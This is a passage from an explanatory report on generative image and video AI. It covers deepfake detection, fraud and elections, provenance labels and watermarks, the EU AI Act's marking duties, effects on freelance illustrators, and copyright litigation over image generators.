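Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new prohibition when it had not yet enforced the Digital Services Act against X. This is a strong objection in the case of X, which the Act already required to assess and reduce such risks. It is weaker for the nudify business because, as Shultz and colleagues point out, the Act's strictest duties apply only to the largest platforms and search engines, while the 200 sites they searched are small and often outside the EU.

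On 3 December, the day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). That is too early to judge the law, but anonymous operators abroad may ignore fines. The Commission has started with companies it can reach, asking Google, Apple and Meta how they keep people from finding and downloading these apps through their services.

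## Deception, mass-produced media and labelling

The EU's ban on nudification apps covers a narrow kind of picture. Most generated pictures are legal and mislead nobody, but for a few cents anyone can now make a convincing photograph of an event that never happened. Viewers have to work out which pictures to believe, by eye or with the help of labels.

### Volume and price

The 4 billion images a week that OpenAI reported in November come to more than half a billion a day, or about 6,600 a second. The September figure of more than 3 billion came without any mention of Codex, so the two counts may not be exactly comparable. Neither figure shows how many pictures people published. A conversation with five corrections presumably counts as several images, and most of those probably never leave the chat.

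Google's published price for developers is 3.4 cents for a 1024 × 1024 pixel picture from Gemini Nano Banana 2.1. The picture takes 1,120 output tokens, at $30 per million. Customers who can wait for their pictures pay half as much.

Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash cost $17.50 per million tokens, or about ten cents a second for 720p video at Google's rate of 5,792 tokens per second. For version 1.2, TrustList lists a price of $12 per million tokens from Google's own pages, which works out to seven cents a second and $1.04 for a 15-second clip. This agrees with the 30% cut that Nangia announced for Google, since 17.50 × 0.7 is 12.25. The same clip costs about 35 cents at 360p, which is good enough for a draft, and about $3.14 at 4K.

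Stock libraries typically charge from well under a dollar, on a large subscription, to ten dollars or more for an ordinary photograph, and often fifty dollars or more for a high-definition clip. A commissioned photograph usually costs hundreds of dollars, and a day's filming costs thousands. A generated picture is not much cheaper than the cheapest stock photograph. Generation saves more on video and on specific scenes that no library has, though a user may pay for several attempts before getting a usable result.

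Stock libraries don't sell photographs of events that never happened, so before image generators, a forger needed skill with an image editor. But putting a false caption on a real photograph has always been easy, and it remains a common way to mislead people.

### Telling generated pictures from real ones

People's accuracy at spotting generated pictures ranges from barely above chance to about 85%, depending heavily on which pictures the researchers chose. In Pavão (2025), *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, 165 people completed 233 sessions, sorting 20 pictures into real and generated in each. The 120 test pictures were difficult cases, real photographs from the web and carefully selected counterparts from the generator Midjourney. People took about seven seconds per picture and got 54% right. Their accuracy improved little with further attempts.

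People did much better with portraits. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) describes a large web experiment, begun in August 2025, in which participants saw one portrait at a time and judged whether it was real or came from GPT-4o or Google's Imagen 3. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that people correctly identified 85.7% of real photographs and 84.7% of portraits generated by the same two models. Participants caught 88.9% of Imagen 3's portraits but only 80.4% of GPT-4o's. At least 60% of them named a painting-like look or the texture as a clue. These clues may not last, because developers are trying to remove such flaws.

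*Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) tested people on a wider range of scenes and reports results separately for everyday and special scenes. The table shows the percentage of pictures that people judged correctly in these tests.

| Pictures | Real ones | Generated ones | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits (GPT-4o and Imagen 3) | 85.7 | 84.7 | about 85 |
| Everyday scenes | 80.1 | 58.3 | 69.2 |
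| Special scenes | 79.4 | 39.6 | 59.5 |
| Difficult cases (Midjourney) | – | – | 54 |

When judging the scenes, people mostly made the mistake of accepting generated pictures as real. They missed about four in ten of the everyday fakes and six in ten of the special ones.

Even a low error rate on real photographs can cause a lot of harm, because most photographs in a typical feed are real. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pictures are generated and people judge them as accurately as they judged everyday scenes. They would flag 58 of the generated pictures and about 180 of the 900 real ones, so three quarters of the flagged pictures would be real. At the accuracy people showed on portraits, six in ten flagged pictures would still be real.

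*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of synthetic legal evidence, summarises earlier work that found a pronounced gap between how well social media users thought they could spot generated material and how well they did. In the portrait data, confidence and accuracy were only loosely correlated (0.38 among 1,667 people).

Practice helps people tell generated pictures from real ones. In the tests on everyday and special scenes, people's accuracy rose from 42% to 56% on generated pictures and from 78% to 82% on real ones after they had seen some examples. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes an experiment with analysts who worked for the United States government in 2024. The analysts judged pictures before and after a 30-minute lesson in which an expert pointed out patterns in 50 generated and seven real pictures. Their judgement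 improved across a varied set of pictures, which is encouraging because earlier training had helped people catch fakes but not recognise real pictures. The lesson used pictures from 2024 generators, and its benefit for pictures from 2026 is unknown.

The evidence on video predates generators like Veo 3 and Sora 2. In 2024, Diel and colleagues combined 56 studies with about 86,000 participants and found that average accuracy at detecting fakes was 57% for video and 53% for still pictures, neither clearly better than guessing. Many of the videos in such studies were face swaps.

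*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* finds that the best models now beat young adults, the strongest human group. But the models are worse calibrated, so their stated confidence is a poorer guide to whether they are right. A newsroom or a court needs to know when a detector is unsure as well as how often it is right.

### When people believe a false picture

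Failing a detection test is different from being harmed by a deception. Test participants know that some of the pictures are fake, which makes them more alert than usual, but they lack everyday clues such as who posted the picture and what other sources report.

In May 2023 a generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter, and American share prices dipped for a few minutes. The local fire department denied that there had been an explosion, and prices recovered. The claim was easy to check because an explosion in such a public place would have had many witnesses.

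Fraud works better when nobody else can check what the victim is shown. Early in 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to criminals after a video call in which the chief financial officer and other colleagues were all fakes. In a case made public in January 2025, a French woman lost €830,000 to swindlers who pretended to be the actor Brad Pitt for more than a year and sent her generated pictures of him in hospital. The pictures were crude enough that many people mocked her online, which suggests that their quality mattered less than her relationship with the swindlers.

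Nobody has a good total for these losses. The consulting firm Deloitte has forecast that generative AI could help raise American fraud losses to $40 billion in 2027, from about $12 billion in 2023. The forecast is an extrapolation of all such fraud and does not estimate how much would have happened without generated media.

OpenAI acknowledged in September that, without safeguards, the greater realism of Images 2.5 could allow more convincing deepfakes of people, places and events.

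### Elections

Counts of generated content in the 2024 elections were small, although researchers and politicians had widely feared that deepfakes would mislead voters on a large scale in that year's many national elections. Meta reported that generated content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year. The Alan Turing Institute found 27 viral pieces of generated content across the British, French and European Parliament elections, and no evidence that they had changed a result.

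The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI-generated election content that the magazine *Wired* had collected. They found no intent to deceive in half of the cases, which included campaigns using AI to make ordinary publicity material. For the deceptive cases, they argued that someone could have made similar content cheaply without AI. The argument is strong when applied to political misinformation, because partisans already share weak fakes that support their beliefs, so a larger supply of fakes changes little.

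These findings have limits. Meta's figure covers only what fact-checkers looked at, and a count of viral items misses anything sent in private messages. The generators of 2024 were also considerably worse than today's, particularly for video with speech.

Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news broadcast on Facebook appeared to show the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She complained, Meta removed the clip, and she won with 63% of the vote. The clip clearly did not decide the election, but the effect of a similar fake on the evening before a close vote would be harder to rule out.

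Even a convincing video may not persuade many people. In experiments that Wittenberg and colleagues published in 2021, Americans were more likely to believe that a politician had said something when they saw it on video than when they read it. But the video changed their opinions only slightly more than the text did. Much of the measured harm in politics is to the people shown, such as the members of the European Parliament depicted in sexual fakes.

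The generators' own filters provide some of the protection against deception. In OpenAI's tests of Images 2.5, about 90% of the adversarial prompts that it classed as political led to a harmless picture, and the checks blocked most of the rest. Forbidden pictures got through in 0.35% of cases for Sunburst, 0.71% for Flare and 1.06% for the older Images 2.0. These rates are consistent with one, two and three pictures out of 282, too few to rank the models reliably. These filters can't stop people from putting false captions on real photographs.

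### When people dismiss a true picture

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named the opposite problem the liar's dividend. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a person caught on camera can claim that the recording is fake. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris at an airport in Detroit was generated by AI, although thousands of people had been there and journalists had filmed them. In September 2025 he said that a video of an object being thrown from a White House window was fake, after his staff had accepted it as real, and told reporters that if something really bad happened he might have to blame AI.

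Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians gain support by calling scandals misinformation. In five experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned of a real politician's scandal from a text or a video, and some then read a statement in which the politician called the story misinformation. The statement raised support for the politician among people who had read about the scandal, and worked better than apologising or saying nothing, but it brought little or no benefit among those who had seen a video.

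The second result is more interesting because participants evidently still trusted video. If they had already doubted it, the dividend should have been greatest there. But the experiments ran from 2020 to 2022, before the public could generate a realistic clip from a typed sentence, and trust in video may have fallen since. Repeating the experiments with participants who use Omni or have used Sora would be more informative than any further count of viral fakes.

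Deepfakes also do harm by creating general doubt. In a British experiment with about 2,000 people, published in 2020, Vaccari and Chadwick showed participants a deepfake of Barack Obama. Few were fully deceived, but many were left uncertain, and the uncertain ones trusted news on social media less. The false alarms in the detection tests fit this finding. If people flag a fifth of real photographs as fake, then a sizeable share of the audience will already doubt a genuine photograph that somebody wants to deny.

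### Feeds full of low-effort material

Many generated pictures, commonly called "slop", are made to attract clicks rather than to mislead anyone about an event. DiResta and Goldstein (2024) studied 120 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 generated pictures, with subjects such as log cabins, children with improbable sculptures, and Jesus made of shrimp. One post with a generated picture got 40 million views and was among the twenty most viewed on Facebook in the third quarter of 2023. Some pages sent their followers to websites full of advertisements or sold them products that did not exist. Commenters often seemed not to know that the pictures were generated, and Facebook's feed also showed them to people who did not follow the pages.

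Video followed once it became cheap to make. In late 2025 the video-editing company Kapwing looked at 15,000 of the most popular YouTube channels, the top 100 in each country, and found 278 that showed nothing but slop. Together these had 63 billion views and an estimated $117 million a year in advertising income. Kapwing also opened a new YouTube account, and 104 of the first 500 short videos YouTube showed it, or 21%, were generated slop. One account is a small sample, and YouTube shows new users whatever is popular before it learns their tastes, so a long-standing user may see much less.

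Mass-producing clips can be profitable because each one costs so little to make. If a 15-second video costs $1.04 and a channel earns a dollar per thousand views, the channel recovers the cost after about 1,040 views. Short videos often earn far less, perhaps five cents per thousand views, which raises the figure to about 20,000. One success among many clips can pay for the failures, so the maker has a reason to post as many as possible. A bad clip wastes only a few seconds of each viewer's time, but photographers and film-makers compete with all these clips for the same attention.

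Some evidence suggests that people tire of mass-produced generated video. Downloads of the Sora app, a feed of only generated clips, had fallen sharply before OpenAI closed it. The billions of views Kapwing reported suggest otherwise, though view counts do not show whether people enjoyed a clip or just let it run.

### Signed metadata

Labels could help with all three problems if they worked. The main labelling standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose labels are called Content Credentials.

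1. The generator makes a picture and computes a hash from the file, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters even one pixel.
2. It writes a record called a manifest, which holds the hash, the name of the tool, and what the tool did, such as creating a picture or editing one.
3. It signs the manifest with a secret key that belongs to the company and stores the signed manifest in the file.
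4. A program that opens the file later computes the hash again and checks the signature against the company's public certificate.

If the hashes match and the signature is valid, the picture is exactly what the company signed. If somebody has repainted a face since then, the hashes differ. An editing program that supports the standard can add its own signed manifest that refers to the previous one, so the manifests record the picture's history.

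OpenAI has attached such records to its pictures since 2024, beginning with DALL·E 3. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) reports that websites may strip the metadata on upload, and that changing the file format, resizing the picture or taking a screenshot can break or drop it. A screenshot, for example, is a new file that copies the picture but not the manifest. People therefore need no skill to remove the label, and they often do it by accident.

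The standard protects against forged labels much better than against missing ones. A swindler cannot easily produce a valid signature from a camera maker or a news agency. The standard may therefore be more useful for proving that real photographs are real than for identifying fakes. Someone facing the liar's dividend needs that proof, but it is available only if the camera signed the picture.

### Hidden watermarks

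A watermark avoids the weakness of metadata by putting the signal in the pixels. A simplified version shows how. Let a secret key assign +1 or −1 at random to each of the 1,048,576 pixels in a picture, and add that number to the pixel's brightness, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Nobody can see a change of one level. To check a picture, the detector takes each pixel's difference from the picture's average brightness, multiplies it by the key's number for that pixel, and averages the results:

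score = average of (brightness − average brightness) × key

In an unmarked picture the pluses and minuses cancel. If brightness typically varies by 50 levels, chance moves the score by about 50 / √1,048,576 ≈ 0.05 from zero. In a marked picture the score is about 1, twenty times as far from zero. If compression for a website destroys three quarters of the signal, the score is still 0.25, five times what chance would usually produce. Because the signal is spread over so many pixels, it survives damage that would ruin a manifest.

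Google DeepMind's SynthID, a more elaborate watermark, uses one trained network to add the mark and another to find it. The training includes damaged copies, so the second network learns to find the mark after cropping or compression. Gowal and colleagues at Google reported in 2025 that the company had marked more than ten billion images and video frames with it. In May 2026 OpenAI adopted SynthID for images from ChatGPT, Codex and its API, and kept the C2PA records. The two complement each other, since a manifest can hold details and a watermark can survive a screenshot. OpenAI extended the watermark to audio in July.

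A determined person can still remove a watermark. Xuandong Zhao and colleagues showed in 2023 that adding noise to a marked picture and having a generator remove the noise produces a picture that looks nearly the same but has new pixel values. This removed one watermark 93% to 99% of the time, while ordinary distortions removed it at most 3% of the time. They did not test SynthID, which is a stronger design. In 2025 Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo reported that their tool UnMarker removed the SynthID mark from 79% of pictures, a figure Google disputed. Watermarks therefore help identify generated pictures from honest or careless people, but swindlers who prepare for months can get round them.

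### What a check can show

OpenAI has a public page where anyone can upload a file to check it for C2PA records and SynthID watermarks from OpenAI. Since the end of July, developers have been able to build the same check into their own products. OpenAI lists images, audio files and PDFs as supported. The check would find nothing in a picture from Midjourney or from Google's own generators. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* criticises the whole scheme for covering only OpenAI's products. OpenAI says it wants to support checks across companies.

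A negative result gives almost no information about a picture's origin. The picture may be a real photograph, the output of another generator, or a generated image that has lost its marks, and OpenAI's tool gives no verdict when the result is negative.

According to OpenAI, a positive result indicates that its tools generated or exported the content, but this does not prove that the pictured event was invented. Someone who uploads a genuine news photograph to ChatGPT and asks for slightly warmer light gets back a picture with OpenAI's marks. A politician could do this to an embarrassing photograph, publish the marked copy and cite the positive result as evidence that the event never happened. The original file, ideally with a camera's signature, is the defence against this.

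### What platforms show

Most people will never upload a picture to a checking page, so a label helps them only if the platform displays it. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded a Sora video with its Content Credentials intact to eight platforms. Only YouTube gave users any sign that the video was generated, and it did so in the description, where few would look. In a larger test the same month, the publication Indicator posted 516 generated pictures and videos on several platforms that had promised to label them, and about 30% were labelled correctly.

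Both tests are a year old, and neither covers OpenAI's adoption of SynthID, which gives platforms a second signal to look for. But the *Post*'s file already contained labels, and the platforms did not pass that information on. A better watermark alone would not fix that.

Labels can also mislead. In two experiments with nearly 5,000 people in Britain and the United States, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that the label "AI-generated" made people rate a headline as less accurate, even when it was true or a person had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. Participants seemed to assume that AI had written the whole article without supervision. The experiments used headlines, and pictures may differ, but the results suggest that a label about how a picture was made can affect whether people believe what it shows.

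Pennycook and colleagues showed in 2020 that when fact-checkers put warnings on only some false headlines, people found the unmarked false ones more believable. Similarly, if platforms label only 30% of generated pictures, viewers may take the other 70% for photographs.

### The AI Act's marking duties

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act now requires companies that provide generators to mark synthetic text, images, video and sound in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect them as generated or manipulated. FEDIL's *AI Act update* summarises the rule for Luxembourg's industry. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable only as far as technically feasible, and the requirement does not apply to tools that merely assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input. This exemption is hard to apply to conversational editing, since the same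 text box can sharpen a photograph or replace everyone in it.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm Cobalt notes. The Commission has published guidelines on it, and a voluntary code of practice covers marking. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the Digital Omnibus, the amendment that also brought in the nudification ban, gave generators already on the market before 2 August until 2 December to comply with the marking duty. The duty therefore now applies to old and new systems alike. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. To comply, OpenAI extended its provenance work to text in the EU on 5 October.

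People and organisations that use generators professionally have a second duty, to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. For an evidently artistic or satirical work, a notice that doesn't spoil it is enough. The rule doesn't cover private individuals, who are outside most of the Act, or platforms that only host what others upload. Article 50 would not have required the platforms in the *Post*'s test to show the label they received.

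Developers of open models also have to mark their output, but they can do little to keep the mark in place. The original Stable Diffusion code added an invisible watermark, which anyone running the model on their own computer could turn off by deleting a line of code.

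## Creative work and copyright

People who make pictures for a living worry that a client who can describe a poster to an image generator may no longer commission one. Economists have measured part of this change, mostly with data from the year or so after the 2022 generators came out. As of late 2026, most of the large copyright cases over image generators are still undecided.

### Job posts after 2022

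Most of the evidence comes from online freelancing platforms, where clients post short jobs and can stop quickly. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* explains that ordinary employment contracts are rigid and bundle many tasks together, so early effects of AI may not appear in the usual employment statistics.

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, found that freelance job posts for image creation on one large platform fell by 17% after image generators appeared. Posts for writing and coding fell by 21% after ChatGPT came out. The study covered 1.4 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*.

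The 17% fall is relative to job posts for work that AI could not yet do. Suppose a platform had 1,000 posts a month for image work before the generators and 913 afterwards, while the comparison posts rose from 1,000 to 1,100. The estimate is then 0.913 / 1.10 = 0.83, a fall of 17%, although the raw count fell by only 9%. The method assumes that image work would otherwise have grown as fast as the comparison jobs. Those included video and audio services, which AI could hardly do in 2022, so a study repeated today would need a different comparison.

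The Brookings article summarises a second study, by Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou, who followed individual freelancers on Upwork. In the occupations most exposed to generative AI, contracts fell by about 2% and earnings by about 5%. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports similar losses in design and image services after DALL-E 2 and Midjourney appeared. These losses are much smaller than 17%, but the two studies measured different things. If some freelancers give up, those who remain share the remaining jobs, so each loses less than the market as a whole. Another study, summarised in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), found that some workers did leave their platform and others bid on fewer jobs.

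Skill does not seem to have protected freelancers much. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) cites suggestive evidence that experienced, top-rated freelancers lost the most, though the 2025 review finds that the effects on high-quality workers are not always statistically significant. The pattern seems different in ordinary employment. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) summarises research in which young workers in exposed occupations lost ground while employment of experienced workers stayed broadly stable, possibly because employers also pay senior designers to deal with clients and judge other people's work, whereas a freelancer's client is often buying one finished picture.

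### Illustrators and film workers since then

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 on image work is thinner, and much of it is self-reported. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) is based on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers. Of the 11 who worked in design and media, ten used AI tools and seven said that AI was replacing work. A graphic designer said that a logo that used to take three to five days now takes AI at most 15 minutes, and that many people were losing their jobs as a result. Thirty interviews can't give a rate for the whole industry, but they show that the same person can use the tools and lose work to them, as 13 of the 30 reported.

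In a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 26% of illustrators said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 37% said their income had fallen in value because of it. Members who had lost work had more reason to answer, so these shares may be too high. But the survey predates image generators that can edit a picture through conversation and reliably render text, both of which make it easier for a client to do without an illustrator.

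The most quoted number for film is a forecast by the consultancy CVL Economics, which surveyed 300 entertainment executives for a report published in early 2024. It estimated that generative AI would affect about 204,000 American jobs by 2026, including jobs that studios merge or redefine as well as those they cut. Employment in Hollywood has fallen since, but studios had also cut spending on streaming, and writers and actors had been on strike in 2023. Nobody has a convincing estimate of how much of the fall is due to AI.

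### Who gained

Some people have gained from image generators. In a 2024 study, Eric Zhou and Dokyun Lee examined more than four million works by over 50,000 users of an art-sharing site. Users who adopted text-to-image tools became about 25% more productive, and viewers were about 50% more likely to mark each of their works as a favourite. Their average work became less novel in its subject, although their most novel works became more so. Users chose whether to adopt the tools, so some adopters may have become more active anyway. More favourites also don't necessarily mean more sales.

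In a 2025 paper, Samuel Goldberg and H. Tai Lam studied a stock-image marketplace after it began to accept generated pictures. The number of pictures on offer grew enormously, new sellers joined and buyers bought more, but the number of sellers who did not use AI fell. Buyers therefore gained from the wider choice, and new sellers gained too, partly at the expense of photographers and illustrators who kept working without AI.

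The journal version of *Who Is AI Replacing?* adds that the writing and coding jobs still posted were more complex and better paid. It is less clear whether this also happened with image work. Average pay can also rise because low-paid jobs disappear, even if pay for the remaining jobs stays the same.

The platform studies cannot show why clients posted fewer jobs. A client who stops posting may be generating pictures instead, may have given the work to an employee who is now faster, or may have less money to spend. Comparing job types controls only for shocks that affected all of them equally, and online spending after the pandemic may have slowed more for design than for office work. Most of the billions of pictures people now generate each week would never have been commissioned, so their number is almost useless for estimating how many commissions illustrators have lost.

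### Is a prompt authorship?

A picture generated from a typed request may have no copyright owner, at least in the United States. If a company uses such a picture as its mascot, a competitor could use it too unless trademark law prevents it. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to keep paying human illustrators, who can sell them the copyright along with the drawing.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025) concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone don't give a person enough control to be the author of the output. Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, not the idea itself. In the Office's view, a prompt supplies ideas and the system determines how they are expressed.

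The Office tested this with a prompt for a cat that wears glasses and smokes a pipe. Perkins Coie's *Copyright Office Solidifies Stance* recounts that the picture included the glasses and pipe but left out the highly detailed wood that the prompt asked for. The system also chose the breed. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, it gave the cat a hand and put clothes under its robe. Diffusion makes such gaps unavoidable because the starting noise determines much of what the prompt leaves open.

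The Office argues that revising a prompt many times doesn't help a copyright claim. In a passage quoted by the National Law Review, it describes this as "re-rolling" the dice and then accepting one of the results. The effort involved doesn't count either, because the Supreme Court rejected hard work as a basis for copyright in 1991. Bounding Into Comics' *US Copyright Office Declares Generative AI Can't Be Protected By Copyright* quotes the report's further argument that users have even less control when the system rewrites their prompts internally. That argument would apply to Willison's pelican pictures, since much of the wording behind them wasn't his.

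People can still hold copyright in parts of a generated picture. If someone uploads their own drawing and it remains visible in the output, copyright covers what they drew. It also covers creative changes made afterwards and the creative arrangement of generated pieces. In the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, the Office protected the text and the arrangement of the pages but not the Midjourney pictures. In January 2025 it registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, whose maker had repeatedly selected regions of a generated picture, regenerated them and combined the results. So someone who uses the Sketch tool in ChatGPT probably has a better claim than someone who types a paragraph, since their own lines may survive in the finished picture.

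### Objections, and the Allen case

Lawyers have criticized the Office's reasoning. Perkins Coie points out that a person who directs a human artist closely enough can become a joint author, and says that the Office doesn't clearly explain why someone who directs a machine can't. The National Law Review's commentator compares repeated prompting with the way many artists work, keeping the accidents they like, and mentions Jackson Pollock's drip paintings. The Office replies that control is what matters, and that Pollock had it even though he couldn't predict each drop, because he chose the colours and layers and moved the paint himself.

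The economist Joshua Gans disagrees with the Office in *The US Copyright Office is Anti-Prompt*, which he illustrated with a generated picture of an official opening a can of worms. He admits that he didn't know what picture the generator would produce, which helps the Office's case.

The comparison with photography is harder to answer. In 1884 the Supreme Court held that a photographer was the author of a portrait of Oscar Wilde because he had arranged the pose, the costume and the light. Courts have since protected photographs that took far less thought, so a careless holiday snapshot has an author, while a generated picture revised hundreds of times may have none. The Copyright Office can answer that even a careless photographer determines what is in the frame by choosing where to stand and when to press the button. The difference is real, but it shrinks as generators follow instructions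 more exactly, which is presumably why the Office limited its conclusion to current technology.

Jason Allen is suing over the Copyright Office's refusal to register *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an image he made with Midjourney that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He says he wrote more than 600 prompts to make it. According to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*, Allen argues that this effort easily meets the threshold of originality and that Midjourney was a tool like a camera.

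In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), government lawyers describe the dispute as narrower than it looks. Allen had edited the Midjourney picture in Photoshop, and the Office was willing to register those edits if he disclaimed the rest. He declined because he wanted to register the whole picture. The lawyers add that the Office has registered thousands of works made with the help of AI. The Colorado court had not ruled as of July, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026).

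In the better-known case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, Stephen Thaler had named his AI system as the sole author of a picture. A federal appeals court held in March 2025 that an author must be human, and the Supreme Court declined to review the case on 2 March 2026 (Mills, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*, 2026). The extent of a human user's rights is still undecided, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026).

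Other countries may set a different standard. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court held that a man owned the copyright in a portrait he had made with Stable Diffusion, because his choice of prompts and settings reflected his own judgement. The American and Chinese positions rest on nearly the same facts about how generators work, but differ over how much of a picture a person has to decide to hold copyright in it.

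### Does a trained model contain the pictures?

Photographers and artists also object to developers copying their pictures to train models. The legal question is whether the copying, or the finished model, infringes copyright.

Getty Images, which sells stock photographs, sued Stability AI in Britain over Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* explains that the remaining copyright question was whether the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. In *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), decided on 4 November, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court held that it was not, because Stable Diffusion does not store the pictures it learned from. Sookman (2025), in *Copyright infringement and AI insights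 from Stability AI v Getty*, notes that she relied on an expert report by Professor Brox that neither side had challenged.

The first Stable Diffusion was too small to store copies of most of its training pictures. Its image network had about 860 million weights, or 1.7 gigabytes at two bytes each, and trained on more than two billion pictures, which leaves less than one byte per picture on average. But some pictures occur in the training data hundreds of times. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues took the captions of the 350,000 most repeated pictures, generated 500 images from each caption, and got near-exact copies of about a hundred of the pictures. So the model did contain a very small share of its training pictures in recoverable form.

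A week after the Getty judgment, a Munich court held that OpenAI's language models contained copies of German song lyrics because the models could reproduce them. The evidence before the British court was that the image model stored no pictures, while the German court could see the lyrics in the chatbot's answers. The two rulings may therefore conflict less than headlines suggested. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, OpenAI indicated that it would appeal.

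Getty won a limited victory on trademarks, since some versions of Stable Diffusion had produced pictures with its watermark. It also got permission to appeal on copyright, where it argues that something can be an infringing copy without containing an actual copy. The judge said this point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models", according to Tobitt (2025), in *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’*. The Court of Appeal is due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Even a win there would not decide whether training in Britain is lawful, because Getty abandoned that claim. It is pursuing the training question in California, where its case is at an early stage.

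### The artists' case in California

Three artists, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, filed the first class action against image-generation companies in January 2023. Their case now covers Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick let the copyright claims go ahead, including the theory that Stable Diffusion contains the artists' works in some form. At that stage he had to assume the artists' allegations were true, so the ruling was not a finding against the companies.

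The main hearing has since moved back twice and is now set for 29 September 2027, with no date for a trial, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). At that hearing the judge is due to consider whether the artists can sue on behalf of a class and whether either side should win without a trial. In a new lawsuit, Evox Productions, a company that photographs cars, has accused Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt of training on at least 100,000 of its pictures, as Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says* reports.

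The companies' main defence in the United States is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Courts consider, among other things, whether the new use has a different purpose and whether it harms the market for the original. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case about books, a federal judge suggested in June 2025 that a flood of competing AI-written works might count as market harm even if none of them copied anything. Law360's *IP Notebook* still called this theory unsettled in September 2026. If courts accept it, the 17% fall in image posts would be relevant but not decisive evidence, because it measures demand for people's labour, while copyright protects the market for their existing works.

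### Darth Vader on request

Film studios have an easier argument because they can point to the generated pictures. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed in September. Their complaints show generated pictures of characters such as Darth Vader and Bart Simpson beside the originals. Copyright can protect a distinctive character in new poses and settings, so the studios don't need to find the particular film frame that Midjourney copied. Midjourney says that training on copyrighted pictures is fair use. Even if it is right, a court could find that the output infringes.

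Blocking the characters' names would not solve the problem, because image generators can produce the characters without them. In early 2024 the researcher Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen got recognisable characters from Midjourney and DALL·E 3 with prompts that named no one. A request for a plumber from a video game, for example, produced Mario. A model links that description to Mario in the same way that it links Mother's Day to carnations.

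On 29 September 2026 a magistrate judge approved terms under which Midjourney must give the studios' lawyers a complete copy of the images and videos, with their captions, used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its other models. According to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026), a named person must swear that Midjourney left nothing out. Outsiders have rarely been able to inspect a commercial generator's training data, but the lawyers and their experts will probably have to keep most of it confidential.

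Midjourney has also asked the judge to dismiss the claim that it helped its users infringe copyright (contributory infringement). It cites a March 2026 Supreme Court ruling that limited internet providers' liability for what their customers do. The studios reply that the ruling still allows claims against companies that deliberately promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The motion was pending at the end of September.

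The argument depends on whether the user or the company makes the picture, which is also the question in the authorship cases. According to Paul Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the judge in the Getty trademark ruling found that a user who follows Stable Diffusion's terms doesn't control the output through the prompt. The Copyright Office takes much the same view of prompts when it considers authorship. If prompts give users so little control, it is harder for a company to argue that its customers drew Darth Vader. But these are separate legal tests in two countries, and a user who types the name has plainly asked for the character.

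Midjourney has meanwhile demanded records from the studios. In June 2026 a magistrate judge ordered them to hand over some data about their use of AI but rejected the broader requests, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. Syzov (2026) writes in *Midjourney* that the company wanted more because evidence that studios train image models on unlicensed material for storyboards would suggest that the practice is normal in the industry. The studios' lawyer called the request a fishing expedition.

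### Asking for a style by name

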